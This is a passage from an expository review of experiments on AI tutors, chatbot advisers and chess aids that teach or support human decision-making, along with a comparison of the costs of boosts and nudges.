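An AI system can avoid creating that kind of dependence if it never gives an answer and only corrects how people look for one. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built such a tutor as a proof of concept. An algorithm works out the best way to plan in a simple game, and the tutor, which isn't a chatbot, compares each step of a learner's planning with that strategy. Learners then play without the tutor, so the experiments test whether they have gained a skill.

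The tutor taught people to look far enough ahead. Callaway and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between starting a manuscript and watching a YouTube video. The video is more pleasant at first, but the manuscript matters much more in the long run, so a person who compares only the next few minutes will choose badly.

### Paying to think

In the game, the player moves a spider from the centre of a web to one of its six corners, gaining or losing money at each of three stops. The web has three branches, and each splits in two before the last stop. The player gains or loses $2 or $4 at the first stop, $4 or $8 at the second, and $24 or $48 at the corner. All the values for a stop are equally likely, and the game draws new ones for every web.

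The amounts are hidden at first. Before moving, the player can click on any stop to reveal its amount for $1 in game money. The clicks show how the player plans. Someone who starts near the centre is thinking about the immediate future, while someone who starts with the corners is thinking about where they want to end up. The fee represents the time and effort that thinking takes in real life.

Callaway and colleagues then treated planning itself as a series of decisions. At each one, the player knows some of the amounts and can either reveal another or stop planning and move. An algorithm worked backwards from the end to find the step with the highest expected winnings after fees. The calculation could be exact because the web is small and all the probabilities are known.

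The best strategy is simple. The player clicks on the corners first and, if one holds $48, goes straight there without checking the stops along the way. If none does, the player goes to the best corner or, if corners tie for best, works backwards from them until one path looks better. Revealing all 12 stops would always identify the best path but would cost $12, while this strategy usually takes only three or four clicks.

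### Scoring a planning step

The tutor scores each click by how much worse it is than the best available step. Callaway and colleagues write this as

loss(*b*, *c*) = max *Q*(*b*, *c*′) − *Q*(*b*, *c*)

Here *b* is what the player knows so far, and *c* is the step they take, which can be a click or the decision to stop and move. *Q*(*b*, *c*) is what they can expect to win, after any further fees, if they take that step and plan perfectly from then on. The maximum is over all the steps *c*′ they could take, so the best step has a loss of zero.

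Suppose a player has revealed five of the six corners. One holds $24, and the other four are negative. The remaining corner is on the same branch as the $24, so the spider would pass the same two stops on the way to either. Those stops are still hidden and are worth nothing on average.

- If the player moves to the $24 corner now, they can expect $24.
- If they reveal the last corner first, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it holds $48. Otherwise they go to the $24. This is worth 0.25 × 48 + 0.75 × 24 − 1 = $29.
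- If they reveal a stop near the centre, they learn nothing that could change their decision. They can still reveal the last corner afterwards, so this is worth 29 − 1 = $28.

Revealing the last corner is therefore the best step. Moving too soon has a loss of $5, and the pointless click has a loss of $1.

After a mistake, the tutor highlights the stops the player should have clicked, or tells them they should have stopped clicking. It also makes them wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. Callaway and colleagues set the scale so that a player who moved without any planning would wait 42 seconds. Perfect planning earns about $40 more per web than a random path, so each dollar of loss adds about one second. In the example, the player would wait about 7 seconds for moving too soon and about 3 for the pointless click.

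This is feedback on the process, because it concerns how the player reaches a decision. Callaway and colleagues gave a second group feedback on actions, which concerns the decision itself. For instance, they told players that they should have moved left instead of right. A third group practised without feedback.

### What people learned

Everyone trained on ten webs. The waiting penalties averaged about 10 seconds per web, so learners waited less than two minutes in total. They then took a test without feedback. On the scoring scale, 0 is what random paths would earn and 100 is the best possible performance, estimated where it was too hard to compute exactly.

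| Test | Feedback on process | Feedback on actions | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A harder, five-step game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The harder game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A web where every stop has the same range | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, with 151 people, the tutor mainly helped those who wouldn't have found the strategy themselves. People who only practised started with a corner in 66% of their test webs, compared with 98% for those who got feedback on the process. This difference accounted for the whole gain in scores.

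Feedback on actions did poorly partly because the amounts change every time, so knowing that left was the right direction in one web is useless in the next. The feedback also judged players by amounts they hadn't seen, so someone who planned perfectly could still be told they had gone the wrong way. A financial adviser who explained why one fund was better would give more useful feedback on actions. The experiments show that feedback on the process can teach a strategy, but they exaggerate its advantage over the feedback a good human teacher would give.

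In the harder game, people routed a plane through a network of airports. It had five steps instead of three, and each click cost three times as much. The tutor's advantage carried over to this game and remained when a new group took the test 24 hours after training. About 84% of that group came back, with similar dropout in all three conditions. The score was higher after a day (81.2 compared with 74.6), but it came from different people, so it doesn't mean that the skill improved overnight. A day is also short compared with the months of follow-up in some of the older training trials.

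In the fourth experiment, Callaway and colleagues removed the feature that made corners special, so the best strategy became complicated, with no simple rule about where to start. Scores still improved, but people used a strategy resembling the best one only 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% for practice alone. The tutor can therefore make people better at a task without teaching them most of what the algorithm found.

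### Taking the skill somewhere else

The road trip was the toughest test of transfer. People played a travel agent looking for a cheap route to any city with an airport. They looked up hotel prices by typing city names into a search engine. Prices varied much more in airport cities than elsewhere, so it again made sense to check the possible destinations first.

On the road trip, the tutor's advantage over practice alone was about 8 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, and its 3-point advantage over feedback on actions was too small to be reliable. Almost everyone the tutor taught learned during training to start at the end, but on the trip they did so only 46% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had practised alone.

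Between the training and the road trip, Callaway and colleagues hinted at the connection by telling people that the web game was a metaphor for life and asking how its lesson could apply to planning a road trip. They say that the effect is probably an upper bound on what to expect in the real world, where nobody gives such a hint.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it wasn't especially effective. They had learned the strategy but not when to use it, which is a serious weakness in a boost. Someone who always starts by considering the distant future will waste effort on decisions where the first step matters most, such as what to do about a leaking pipe. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

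They also tested which part of the feedback improved scores. The complete version raised scores to 87.5, from 75.8 with practice alone. Waiting penalties alone gave 77.7 and information about the best step alone gave 71.8, neither reliably different from practice alone. People seem to need both to know what they should have done and to have a reason to care. This is a problem for commercial advisers, since few customers would stay with one that made them wait 42 seconds whenever they were hasty.

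Other ways of teaching may not need penalties. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) cites earlier work in which videos of the best sequence of clicks were as effective at teaching people as immediate feedback. Demonstrations might work without penalties because a video shows the whole strategy in order, while a correction covers only one step.

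### Writing the strategy down

If the best strategy is as simple as "start with the corners", it seems easier to just tell people. Becker and colleagues did this with AI-generated instructions. Their method computes a strategy for the web game, describes it as a logical formula, and turns the formula into ordered steps. A dictionary then replaces the game's terms with those of a real task, so "corners" become distant hotels or long-term interest rates.

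The first experiment tested whether people find ordered steps easier than a flowchart. Among 42 participants, 85% of clicks matched the strategy when people had the steps, compared with 69% when they had the flowchart. People with the steps were also about a third faster. These steps were written by hand, but the second experiment used generated ones.

In that second experiment, 109 people planned road trips and chose mortgages. Each mortgage had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the 25 years after that. People could reveal up to three rates before choosing one of three mortgages. The advice was to look at the longest-term rates first. With this advice, they chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% without it. They also planned better road trips, although only about half of their searches followed the strategy.

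The advice stayed on the screen throughout, so nobody knows whether people could have chosen well without it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people may have understood why the long-term rates mattered, or may simply have followed instructions. The mortgage task makes it hard to tell which, because the best option was always the one whose rates fell over time. Testing people without the advice on new mortgages, including some where the early rates determined the best option, would have distinguished these explanations.

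The method is also less automatic than the term "AI-generated" suggests. Researchers wrote the dictionary and chose its wording after pilot studies of what people would follow. This is reasonable, but researchers must do the same work for each new kind of decision.

### Teaching people to choose projects

Later tutors used more realistic problems. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) presented a tutor that taught planning when the available information isn't fully reliable, but described such tutors as still limited to highly simplified settings. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, based their task on a real decision by an Iranian financial institution, which had five possible projects and six experts to rate them on six criteria.

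Learners could ask for up to five ratings, each for a fee, before choosing a project. In the computed strategy, the learner first asks one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project on the most important criterion, organisational readiness. If the project gets top marks, the learner asks the other reliable expert for a second opinion and chooses the project if both experts agree. Otherwise, the learner moves on to another project.

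Heindrich and Lieder randomly assigned 301 people to this tutor, a fake tutor with random feedback, or practice without a tutor. The session took a median of 22 minutes. On a scale where asking for ratings at random scores 0, people scored 0.33 with the real tutor, 0.02 with the fake one and −0.02 without a tutor. The computed strategy scored 1.17, so the tutor closed a little over a quarter of the gap.

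People learned some parts of the strategy much better than others. With the tutor, 73% of their first requests went to one of the most reliable experts, compared with 43% with practice alone. But when they should have asked for a second opinion, they did so only 11% of the time, compared with 7% with practice alone.

This result is disappointing, given that the strategy fits in four sentences. No group in the experiment only read those sentences, so it is unclear whether the tutor worked better than a written note would have. Becker's results suggest that people would have done quite well with the note, at least while they could look at it.

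Overlapping teams developed all of these tutors and instructions, and Falk Lieder co-authored each study. Independent replication would make the results more convincing.

### Coaching by language models

Language models can comment on tasks that nobody has turned into a game with known probabilities. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 94 novice counsellors practised on simulated patients in a 75-minute session. Some, randomly chosen, also got feedback on their replies from a language model trained on examples from experts. When a reply needed work, the feedback explained what the counsellor should aim for at that point and what to change, and suggested an alternative wording.

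Counsellors who got the feedback improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who only practised didn't improve on either skill, and their empathy got worse. Louie and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulated patients objected to hasty suggestions but responded similarly to warm and cold replies. Practice with an AI can teach bad habits if the AI reacts unrealistically.

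This feedback combines both of Callaway's types, since it offers different wording and a better way of thinking about the conversation. However, the evidence that it works comes from other language models' scores of further chats with simulated patients in the same session, so real clients might not notice any difference.

Whether coaching works depends on the feedback it gives. *ACE* (2024) tested a language-model coach for negotiation. The coach's targeted feedback improved the prices people negotiated by 0.38 standard deviations, while a feedback method that had already worked for AI negotiators did not help people. People who received that other feedback or none at all rated their own improvement almost as highly (4.19 and 4.17) as those who received the targeted feedback (4.34), so asking users whether they have learned something is a poor test.

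*Language and Experience* (2025) found a similar mismatch in games. Advice written by a model helped other models learn, but its small benefit for human players wasn't statistically reliable. Human advice included analogies and tips on how to approach the game, such as taking time to look for safe patterns. The models had trouble using these, though people use them readily.

A good coach also has to work out what the learner is missing. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave language models a planning task in which they had to decide what to teach next. Most of the models made choices much like those of an ideal teacher who infers the gaps in a learner's knowledge. Prompting them to reason about those gaps didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. The learners were hypothetical, so the study shows that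 models can pick a sensible lesson but doesn't show whether people would learn from it.

Feedback can also be about how people use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people solving problems with an assistant got short summaries of what they had asked it to do and which parts of the method they had worked through themselves. A bar showed how the work was divided, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The study reports that this feedback reduced how much work people gave the assistant. That is promising, but people can do more of the work themselves and still do it badly.

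### When no best strategy exists to compute

The web tutor can calculate exactly how bad a mistake is because the game specifies everything that matters, including the goal, but most requests for advice don't. Becker's mortgage task assumed that people would keep the loan for 31 years. Suppose a buyer expects to sell after six. On average, the mortgage with falling rates charges 2.5% in the first year and 1.5% in each of the next five, a total of 10 percentage points. The one with rising rates charges 0.5% in the first year and then 1.5%, a total of 8. The supposedly worst mortgage is now the cheapest, and a buyer who follows the instruction to look at the long-term rates first would start with the wrong column. An adviser would have to ask how long the buyer expects to keep the loan before it could compute anything, and the buyer might not know.

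Even a well-defined problem can be too large to solve exactly. In the project task, a person can request any of 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 ratings. Each is either unknown or a score from one to five, so there are 6¹⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, possible states of knowledge. Heindrich and Lieder's algorithm gets around this by looking only one request ahead. This worked well in their tests, but they warn that it could fail when the criteria depend on each other.

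Faster computers won't fix a bad model, though. Heindrich and Lieder estimated how reliable each expert was by checking how closely that expert agreed with the others. By this measure, an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong looks unreliable, and the tutor would teach people to ignore that expert. They also used rough guesses for the cost of asking an expert ($5,000) and the amount at stake ($10 million), and they say it is unknown how precise such estimates need to be.

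A chatbot also can't see most of a user's thinking. In the web game, people have to click to get information, so their planning leaves a record. Callaway and colleagues note that even there, people may do some planning the clicks don't capture. A user who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may have thought about it for a year or for five minutes, and the question could look the same.

An exact solution isn't always necessary. Nobody has solved chess, but the program AlphaZero plays it better than any human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed examples to four top grandmasters, all of whom then did better than their own baseline. Four people without a comparison group is very little evidence, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Chess does provide a clear test of whether an idea is good, because games have winners,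 whereas someone who changes careers never finds out how the old one would have gone.

A language model can still comment on the user's reasoning in such cases, for example by pointing out that they have considered only the salary. But without a value for *Q*, it can't reliably tell a $1 mistake from a $40 one, and it may correct both with equal confidence.

For now, the method fits best where part of a decision can be computed, as with the two funds in the Bayreuth experiment. A saver paying in 45 units who looks only at the management fee will choose fund B. Ignoring growth, fund B leaves them with (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 units, while fund A would leave (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1. They lose about 1.3 units per payment by not checking the other fee, which takes a few seconds. An AI adviser could see which fees the saver had asked about, point out the one they missed, and leave them to do the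 comparison. It couldn't calculate in the same way whether the saver should be investing at all.

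## AI advisers that answer, flag or ask questions

A chatbot can discuss whether someone should invest at all, even though nobody can compute the right answer. Its designer has to decide whether it should answer the question, flag that the decision needs care, or ask the user questions about it. Researchers have compared these designs on everyday choices, chess, investing and school mathematics. Answers generally helped people most while the AI was available, but several of the experiments suggest a drawback afterwards.

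### A chatbot that answers and one that asks

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a series of questions, most of which try to trigger a well-known bias. Three of the four groups had access to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

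- The first group had no AI.
- The second could open a chat under each question or ignore it.
- The third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering.
- The fourth also had to send a message, but its chatbot had instructions to ask open-ended questions instead of giving answers.

BIT calls the optional version the "Nudge LLM". The name refers to how people reached the chatbot, not to its advice, which came from the same instructions as in the third group. The fourth group's instructions are close to what Koralus proposes. They told the model to focus on how to think instead of what to think, and suggested questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?" The model could also name and explain common decision traps.

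One scenario was about sunk costs, money that people can't get back whatever they do. Participants imagined they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the library was offering a better space for free. Half were told they had already paid the hotel $300, and the rest that they had paid a $30 deposit and would owe $270 on the day. Without AI, people who had paid in full were 29 points more likely to stay with the hotel than those who had paid the deposit. With the required chatbot, the gap was 16 points.

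Another scenario tested outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver takes an industrial route, on which 11% of drivers reach the airport late, instead of an express route, on which 15% do. In one version the trip goes smoothly, and in the other a truck blocks the road and the passenger misses the flight. Without AI, the missed flight made people 32 points more likely to choose the express route next time, even though one unlucky trip is a poor reason to switch. With the required chatbot, the difference was 10 points.

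| | No AI | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot | Questioning chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost gap | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome-bias gap | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Drop in cheap choices when a decoy appears | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Median time for the whole survey | 5m 59s | 7m 20s | 9m 49s | 9m 48s |
| People who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

(Some of the gaps follow from BIT's regression coefficients.)

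The required chatbot did harm in the task in the third row. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a bundle of print and online for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which is plainly worse than the bundle and can make the bundle look like a bargain. Without AI, the decoy didn't increase sales of the bundle, although fewer people chose the online subscription. With the required chatbot, that drop was three times as large.

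BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. When there were only two options, the model could mistake the higher price for a trick, which pushed people towards the cheaper subscription. When there were three, it could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, then make that bias worse in the same reply by recommending the bundle as the most logical choice.

In the anchoring question, people first saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. The correct answer is about 9,900. Without AI, seeing the larger number raised the median estimate by about 24,000. This effect fell to about 2,000 with the required chatbot but was still around 20,000 with the questioning chatbot. The likely reason is that a chatbot can supply a roughly correct figure. People who don't know the figure can't work it out by reflection,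 so the question wasn't a fair test of a chatbot that isn't supposed to answer.

### Why the questions did so little

The questioning chatbot didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. The small improvement on sunk costs in the table is misleading. Among people who had paid only the deposit, about 23% kept the hotel without AI, compared with about 30% with the questioning chatbot. Among those who had paid in full, the figures were 52% and 53%. The gap between the groups narrowed because more people who had paid only the deposit chose to pay another $270 for the worse room.

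The questions may have been too general. BIT gave the model the same list of suggested questions for magazines, taxi routes and hotel rooms. Asking what success looks like doesn't point people to the mistake in the hotel scenario, whereas "Which room would you pick if both were free from now on?" would. The more successful lessons on expected value and the AI tutor for planning were much more specific about what people should do differently.

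The questioning chatbot did change answers to a moral problem. Participants judged whether it is acceptable to switch a runaway train from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one, and whether it is acceptable to shove a large man in front of the train to stop it. Without AI, about 85% approved of switching the track and about 14% of shoving the man, a gap of 71 percentage points. With the questioning chatbot, the gap was about 56 points. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice the similarities between the two cases. Greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgment, though. As BIT also notes, a Kantian could say that the cases deserve different answers because shoving the man uses him as a means and switching the track doesn't.

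BIT then took the chatbots away and asked two new questions, one about a gym membership with a decoy and one about a cinema ticket. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, so by this measure none of the chatbots made people better or worse at avoiding these biases.

One short chat about a hotel isn't much of a lesson, though.

 

The two new questions were also poor tests of skill. In the cinema question, some people already had a ticket for a film with terrible reviews, and others would still have to buy one. Someone who ignores sunk costs may still be more willing to go if they already have a ticket, because they have nothing more to pay. The hotel scenario has the same flaw. Since the first decoy hadn't increased sales of the bundle among people without AI, there may also have been little decoy effect to unlearn.

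The dropouts are a further problem. More than a third of the people assigned to the questioning chatbot never finished, and BIT warns that, in the worst case, uneven dropout could shrink or even reverse some of its results. (BIT's appendix also lists 1,081 people in the optional group after removing the fastest 5%, although only 1,072 finished. This appears to be a misprint for 1,018, which makes the four groups add up to 3,793.)

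### Flagging the moment to think

A flag tells the user that a decision matters without naming an option. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares flags with direct answers in an experiment on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. Chess suits this comparison because computers give extremely accurate advice and researchers can measure how good each move is.

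The participants played full games. In some, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments but left them to find the move. They also played games without help.

Seeing the best move helped players on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Flags helped less at the critical moment, but players also did better on the following moves. Both kinds of help were better than none.

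Poulidis and colleagues think players who were told the best move put in less effort and so weren't ready for what came next. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Laziness may not be the whole explanation. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is only best if the player also finds the best follow-up moves. A chess computer might recommend sacrificing a rook because it leads to a win eight moves later. An amateur who plays the sacrifice but misses the sixth move loses the rook for nothing, even if they were trying hard. A financial adviser could make the same mistake by giving a forgetful client a portfolio that needs rebalancing every month.

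The two explanations call for different remedies. If players stop thinking, the adviser should make them work out the move first. If they can't follow the plan, the adviser should recommend a slightly weaker move that they know how to continue.

Flags also worked much better for experts, who gained over 70% as much from them as from seeing the best move. Weaker players often needed more explicit help. This makes sense because a flag is useful only to someone who can find the answer once they start looking. For example, a warning to check both fees will only worry a saver who doesn't know how to combine them.

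By the definitions used here, a flag is an educative nudge. It alerts players to a critical position, but noticing such positions is a large part of chess skill, and the AI does that part for them. The better play on later moves came within the same games, so it shows that players were more engaged, not that they had become better at chess.

### A button that reveals the answer

A separate trial did measure learning over 12 weeks. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an app that chess-club members used alongside their normal coaching. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the trial had 216 participants, about half of them aged 18 or younger.

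All the students played against a chess program set to their own level, and the app alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. Some students, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who had a button for on-demand AI help had a learning gain of 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. Students with the button also completed fewer training games and felt less sense of accomplishment. They pressed it more often as the weeks went by, even though they knew they were relying on it too much.

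The harm was concentrated in positions that students found difficult but could have solved with effort. Asking for help with a position far beyond their level probably does little harm, since they wouldn't have learned much from struggling with it either. But students have to judge for themselves which positions they could solve, just when giving up is most tempting.

Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show how much of the 64% came from the alerts and explanations, and how much from coaching and three months of chess. The students with the button also practised less, which may partly explain their smaller gain. The students without the button still saw plenty of answers, but only after committing to a move, much as learners did with the AI planning tutor. It therefore doesn't seem necessary to withhold answers forever, as long as people try first.

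### Building on the user's own reasoning

An adviser can also make people try first by asking for their plan and then commenting on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this design, called ExtendAI, with a more conventional one called RecommendAI. The 21 participants used both on a simulated trading platform.

Participants had to build a diversified portfolio from 31 exchange-traded funds, which can be bought and sold like shares. They invested for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years, so that they wouldn't just buy their own favourites. RecommendAI suggested funds that suited the current portfolio. ExtendAI asked users to write down what they intended to buy or sell and why, then returned their text with its feedback inserted in bold.

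Suppose a user writes that adding a technology fund to an American fund will spread the risk. ExtendAI could comment beside that sentence that the two funds hold many of the same companies and tend to fall together. Inexperienced investors often overlook this, and the comment's placement makes it hard to misunderstand. RecommendAI might suggest a better fund without the user learning what was wrong with their reasoning.

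ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. RecommendAI took less effort and gave people more new ideas, which is an advantage because feedback on a plan can easily stay within the limits of that plan. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall. The study had only 21 participants and its task had no single right answer, so the difference in outcomes is only suggestive.

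Reicherts and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ma and colleagues, which compared recommendations on a text classification task with a balanced list of evidence for each answer, and with an AI that argued against whichever answer the user preferred. Each design had strengths, and recommendations weren't always the most effective.

In another study, pilots accepted an AI more readily and over-relied on it less often when it gave continuous support, such as highlighting constraints at nearby airports, instead of recommending where to land. Pilots decided faster when the AI combined this support with recommendations. Speed could matter much more than learning when a pilot is choosing where to divert a plane.

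ExtendAI is best described as a short-term boost that also includes some recommendations. Writing out a rationale takes effort, and the feedback may help users understand their own portfolio. But the experiment measured decisions people made with the AI's help, so it can't show a long-term boost.

### Homework help and study modes

School mathematics provides a clearer test, because students eventually have to sit an exam without the AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) compared a plain chatbot with a tutoring version in a trial of about 1,000 high-school students, described in Edutopia's *How AI Vaporizes Long-Term Learning* (2025). AI improved the students' scores while they were using it but weakened their learning.

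Students who reviewed mathematics with ChatGPT later did worse than those who hadn't used it, according to The Conversation. Students who used a tutoring version that gave hints did no better than those without AI, which suggests that replacing answers with hints may not be enough to help students learn. The tutoring version also left students overconfident, and students who think they have understood a topic will stop revising it.

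Ordinary use of chatbots for studying has a similar problem with memory. In André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, university students learned about AI and machine learning with either ChatGPT or traditional methods, then took a surprise test 45 days later. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*, reports that the ChatGPT group tended to remember less. The delay makes this a useful test of retention, but remembering facts about machine learning isn't a decision skill.

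Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested a chatbot tutor during a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Some students worked through practice problems in a fixed order. For the rest, an algorithm used their conversations with the chatbot to choose problems of suitable difficulty. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the fixed-order group on a final exam that they took without help.

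This gain moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, which is modest but worthwhile for something so easy to repeat. The researchers equate it with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", which sounds like a lot for a change in the order of exercises. Greater engagement seems to explain the gain, which fits the chess-club trial, where the students who learned less also practised less. The trial that reordered the exercises varied nothing else, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot itself taught.

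Several AI companies now offer study or learning modes, in which a chatbot gives hints and asks questions before answering. The trials described here tested researchers' own tutors and prompts, so they don't show how well any of these products work. But they suggest a possible weakness, because a student who can leave study mode with one click and get the finished answer is in much the same position as the chess students with the button. Locking students into study mode wouldn't solve this, since they could open another chatbot. It may be better to offer the finished answer within study mode, but only after the student has made a serious attempt.

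### Which designs are boosts

| Design | Type | Result without the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| BIT's required chatbot | Mostly recommendation | No difference minutes later |
| BIT's questioning chatbot | Intended as a boost | No difference minutes later |
| Best move in chess | Recommendation | Worse on the next moves |
| Flag in chess | Educative nudge | Better on the next moves |
| Chess alerts, with explanations after each attempt | Long-term boost, probably | Learning gain of 64%, or 30% with the answer button |
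| ExtendAI | Short-term boost, with some recommendations | Not measured |
| Plain chatbot in mathematics | Answers on request | Worse than no AI |
| Mathematics tutor with hints | Intended as a boost | No gain |

The chess-club app without the button is the strongest candidate for a long-term boost, because it trained a skill and the students who used it improved a great deal. But no group trained without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the app. BIT's questioning chatbot and the mathematics tutor had similar aims, but neither made people measurably better at the task.

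The language models in these experiments are out of date. Google has released newer Flash models since Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, which Reicherts and colleagues used to develop their prompts. The mathematics trial used a version of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might well give coherent advice about the magazine decoy, or ask a sharper question about the hotel. But better answers wouldn't necessarily help people learn. The chess advice was already far better than anything the players could have worked out, and they still played worse after following it.

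## When the time spent teaching is worth it

Chess players usually want to get better at chess, so they have a reason to take lessons. A saver choosing between two funds may only want to pick the better one. Whether an adviser should teach that saver depends on how much time and effort the lesson takes and how often the saver will use it, compared with getting an answer each time.

### What a lesson costs

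The most obvious drawback of a boost is the time it takes the user. *When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) mentions boosts that take from a few minutes to a school year. The table adds two others for comparison.

| Boost | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Writing about one's worries to reduce exam anxiety | 5–10 minutes |
| AI tutor for choosing projects | 22 minutes (median) |
| Training in natural frequencies | Under 2 hours |
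| Rules of thumb for business owners in Ecuador | 4 hours, plus a 30-day challenge |
| Course on resisting sexual assault, for first-year women at university | 12 hours |
| Bedtime maths stories, for parents who are anxious about maths | Regular sessions over a school year |

The bedtime stories took time but were worth it. By the end of the year, the children of the anxious parents were almost three months ahead of a control group in maths. Hertwig points out, though, that this depended on families making time for the stories regularly.

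Using a skill also takes time. A clinician who has learned to turn percentages into counts may still need a minute to do it, while reading an answer takes seconds. Talking to an AI can be slow even if the user learns nothing. The chatbots in BIT's experiment took up to 10 seconds to reply, which partly explains why people who had to use them took longer.

Some people quit a lesson or never start it, like many of those assigned to BIT's questioning chatbot and many of the Ecuadorian owners invited to the short class. A designer who counts only the people who finish will overestimate the benefit of offering the lesson.

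Skills need upkeep after they are taught, because people forget and circumstances change. The rule for comparing the two funds would give wrong answers if a bank added a charge for closing the account. Herzog and Hertwig say that very few studies have examined whether boosts work in the long term, so designers mostly have to guess how often users need a refresher.

Nudges can need upkeep too. *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies* (Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel, 2018) cites a study in which the effects of a single nudge to save energy wore off quickly. After two years of repeated nudges, the effects faded by only 10% to 20% a year, perhaps because people had formed new habits.

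Developing the lesson also costs money, and Hertwig concedes that some boosts may cost too much to be worthwhile. AI should help, since a chatbot can give the same lesson a million times for little more than the cost of running it. But the lesson still takes up each user's time, so a firm that looks only at its own costs could easily teach too much.

### Nudges per dollar

The best-known cost comparison favours nudges. *Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?* (Benartzi, Beshears and colleagues, 2017) divided the effect of various policies by what they cost to run. Its main example is an experiment with 806,861 members of the US military who weren't contributing to a retirement plan, some of whom got an email. Over the following month, 1.6% to 2.1% of those who got an email joined the plan, depending on what it said, compared with 1.1% of those who didn't get one.

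This is a small effect, but the emails cost only $5,000 to develop and send. They brought in about 5,200 extra savers, at roughly $1 each, and about $1.4 million in extra contributions in the first month. Benartzi and colleagues assumed the effect would shrink steadily to nothing over a year, which gives about $8 million in extra contributions, or $1,600 for every dollar spent. By their calculations, that is more than 100 times what a dollar of tax incentives achieves.

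*Should Governments Invest More in Nudges?*, by Flynn and Li, found smaller but still impressive returns at a company that required new employees to choose a contribution rate within a month. The requirement raised contributions by at least $200 per employee and cost about $2 per employee, so each dollar spent produced about $100 in savings. The paper also found that telling people how their electricity use compared with their neighbours' saved more electricity per dollar than either financial incentives or education.

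However, saving more doesn't necessarily make people better off. The $8 million was the service members' own money, and some of them may have needed it to pay off a credit card. Benartzi and colleagues take the government's goals as given and say their figures don't show whether more saving is good.

They also leave out the time people spent reading the emails. Suppose 800,000 people spent 15 seconds each and their time was worth $15 an hour (the reading time and hourly value are invented). That comes to about 3,300 hours, or $50,000, ten times the official cost. The return falls from $1,600 per dollar to about $145, which is still very good. But giving the same people a two-hour lesson would use $24 million of their time, three times the total extra savings. A lesson would have to improve many later decisions to justify that.

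Benartzi and colleagues, who include Thaler and Sunstein, probably also gave nudges an advantage by choosing behaviours that nudge units had already worked on, as they acknowledge. Chicago Booth Review quotes them calling their calculations "selective but systematic", which seems fair.

Tor and Klick (2022), in *When Should Governments Invest More in Nudging?*, reanalysed some of the policies that Benartzi and colleagues had studied. They argue that Benartzi and colleagues included some costs and excluded others in ways that favoured nudges. After correcting for this, they found that nudges didn't consistently beat traditional policies. They also say that governments should compare policies by all their costs and benefits instead of by their effect per dollar.

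None of this shows whether nudges are better value than boosts. The original comparison used traditional education rather than boosts, and the savings figures cover only one year. Most of a good lesson's costs come at the start, and its benefits come later, so a one-year comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

### A break-even rule

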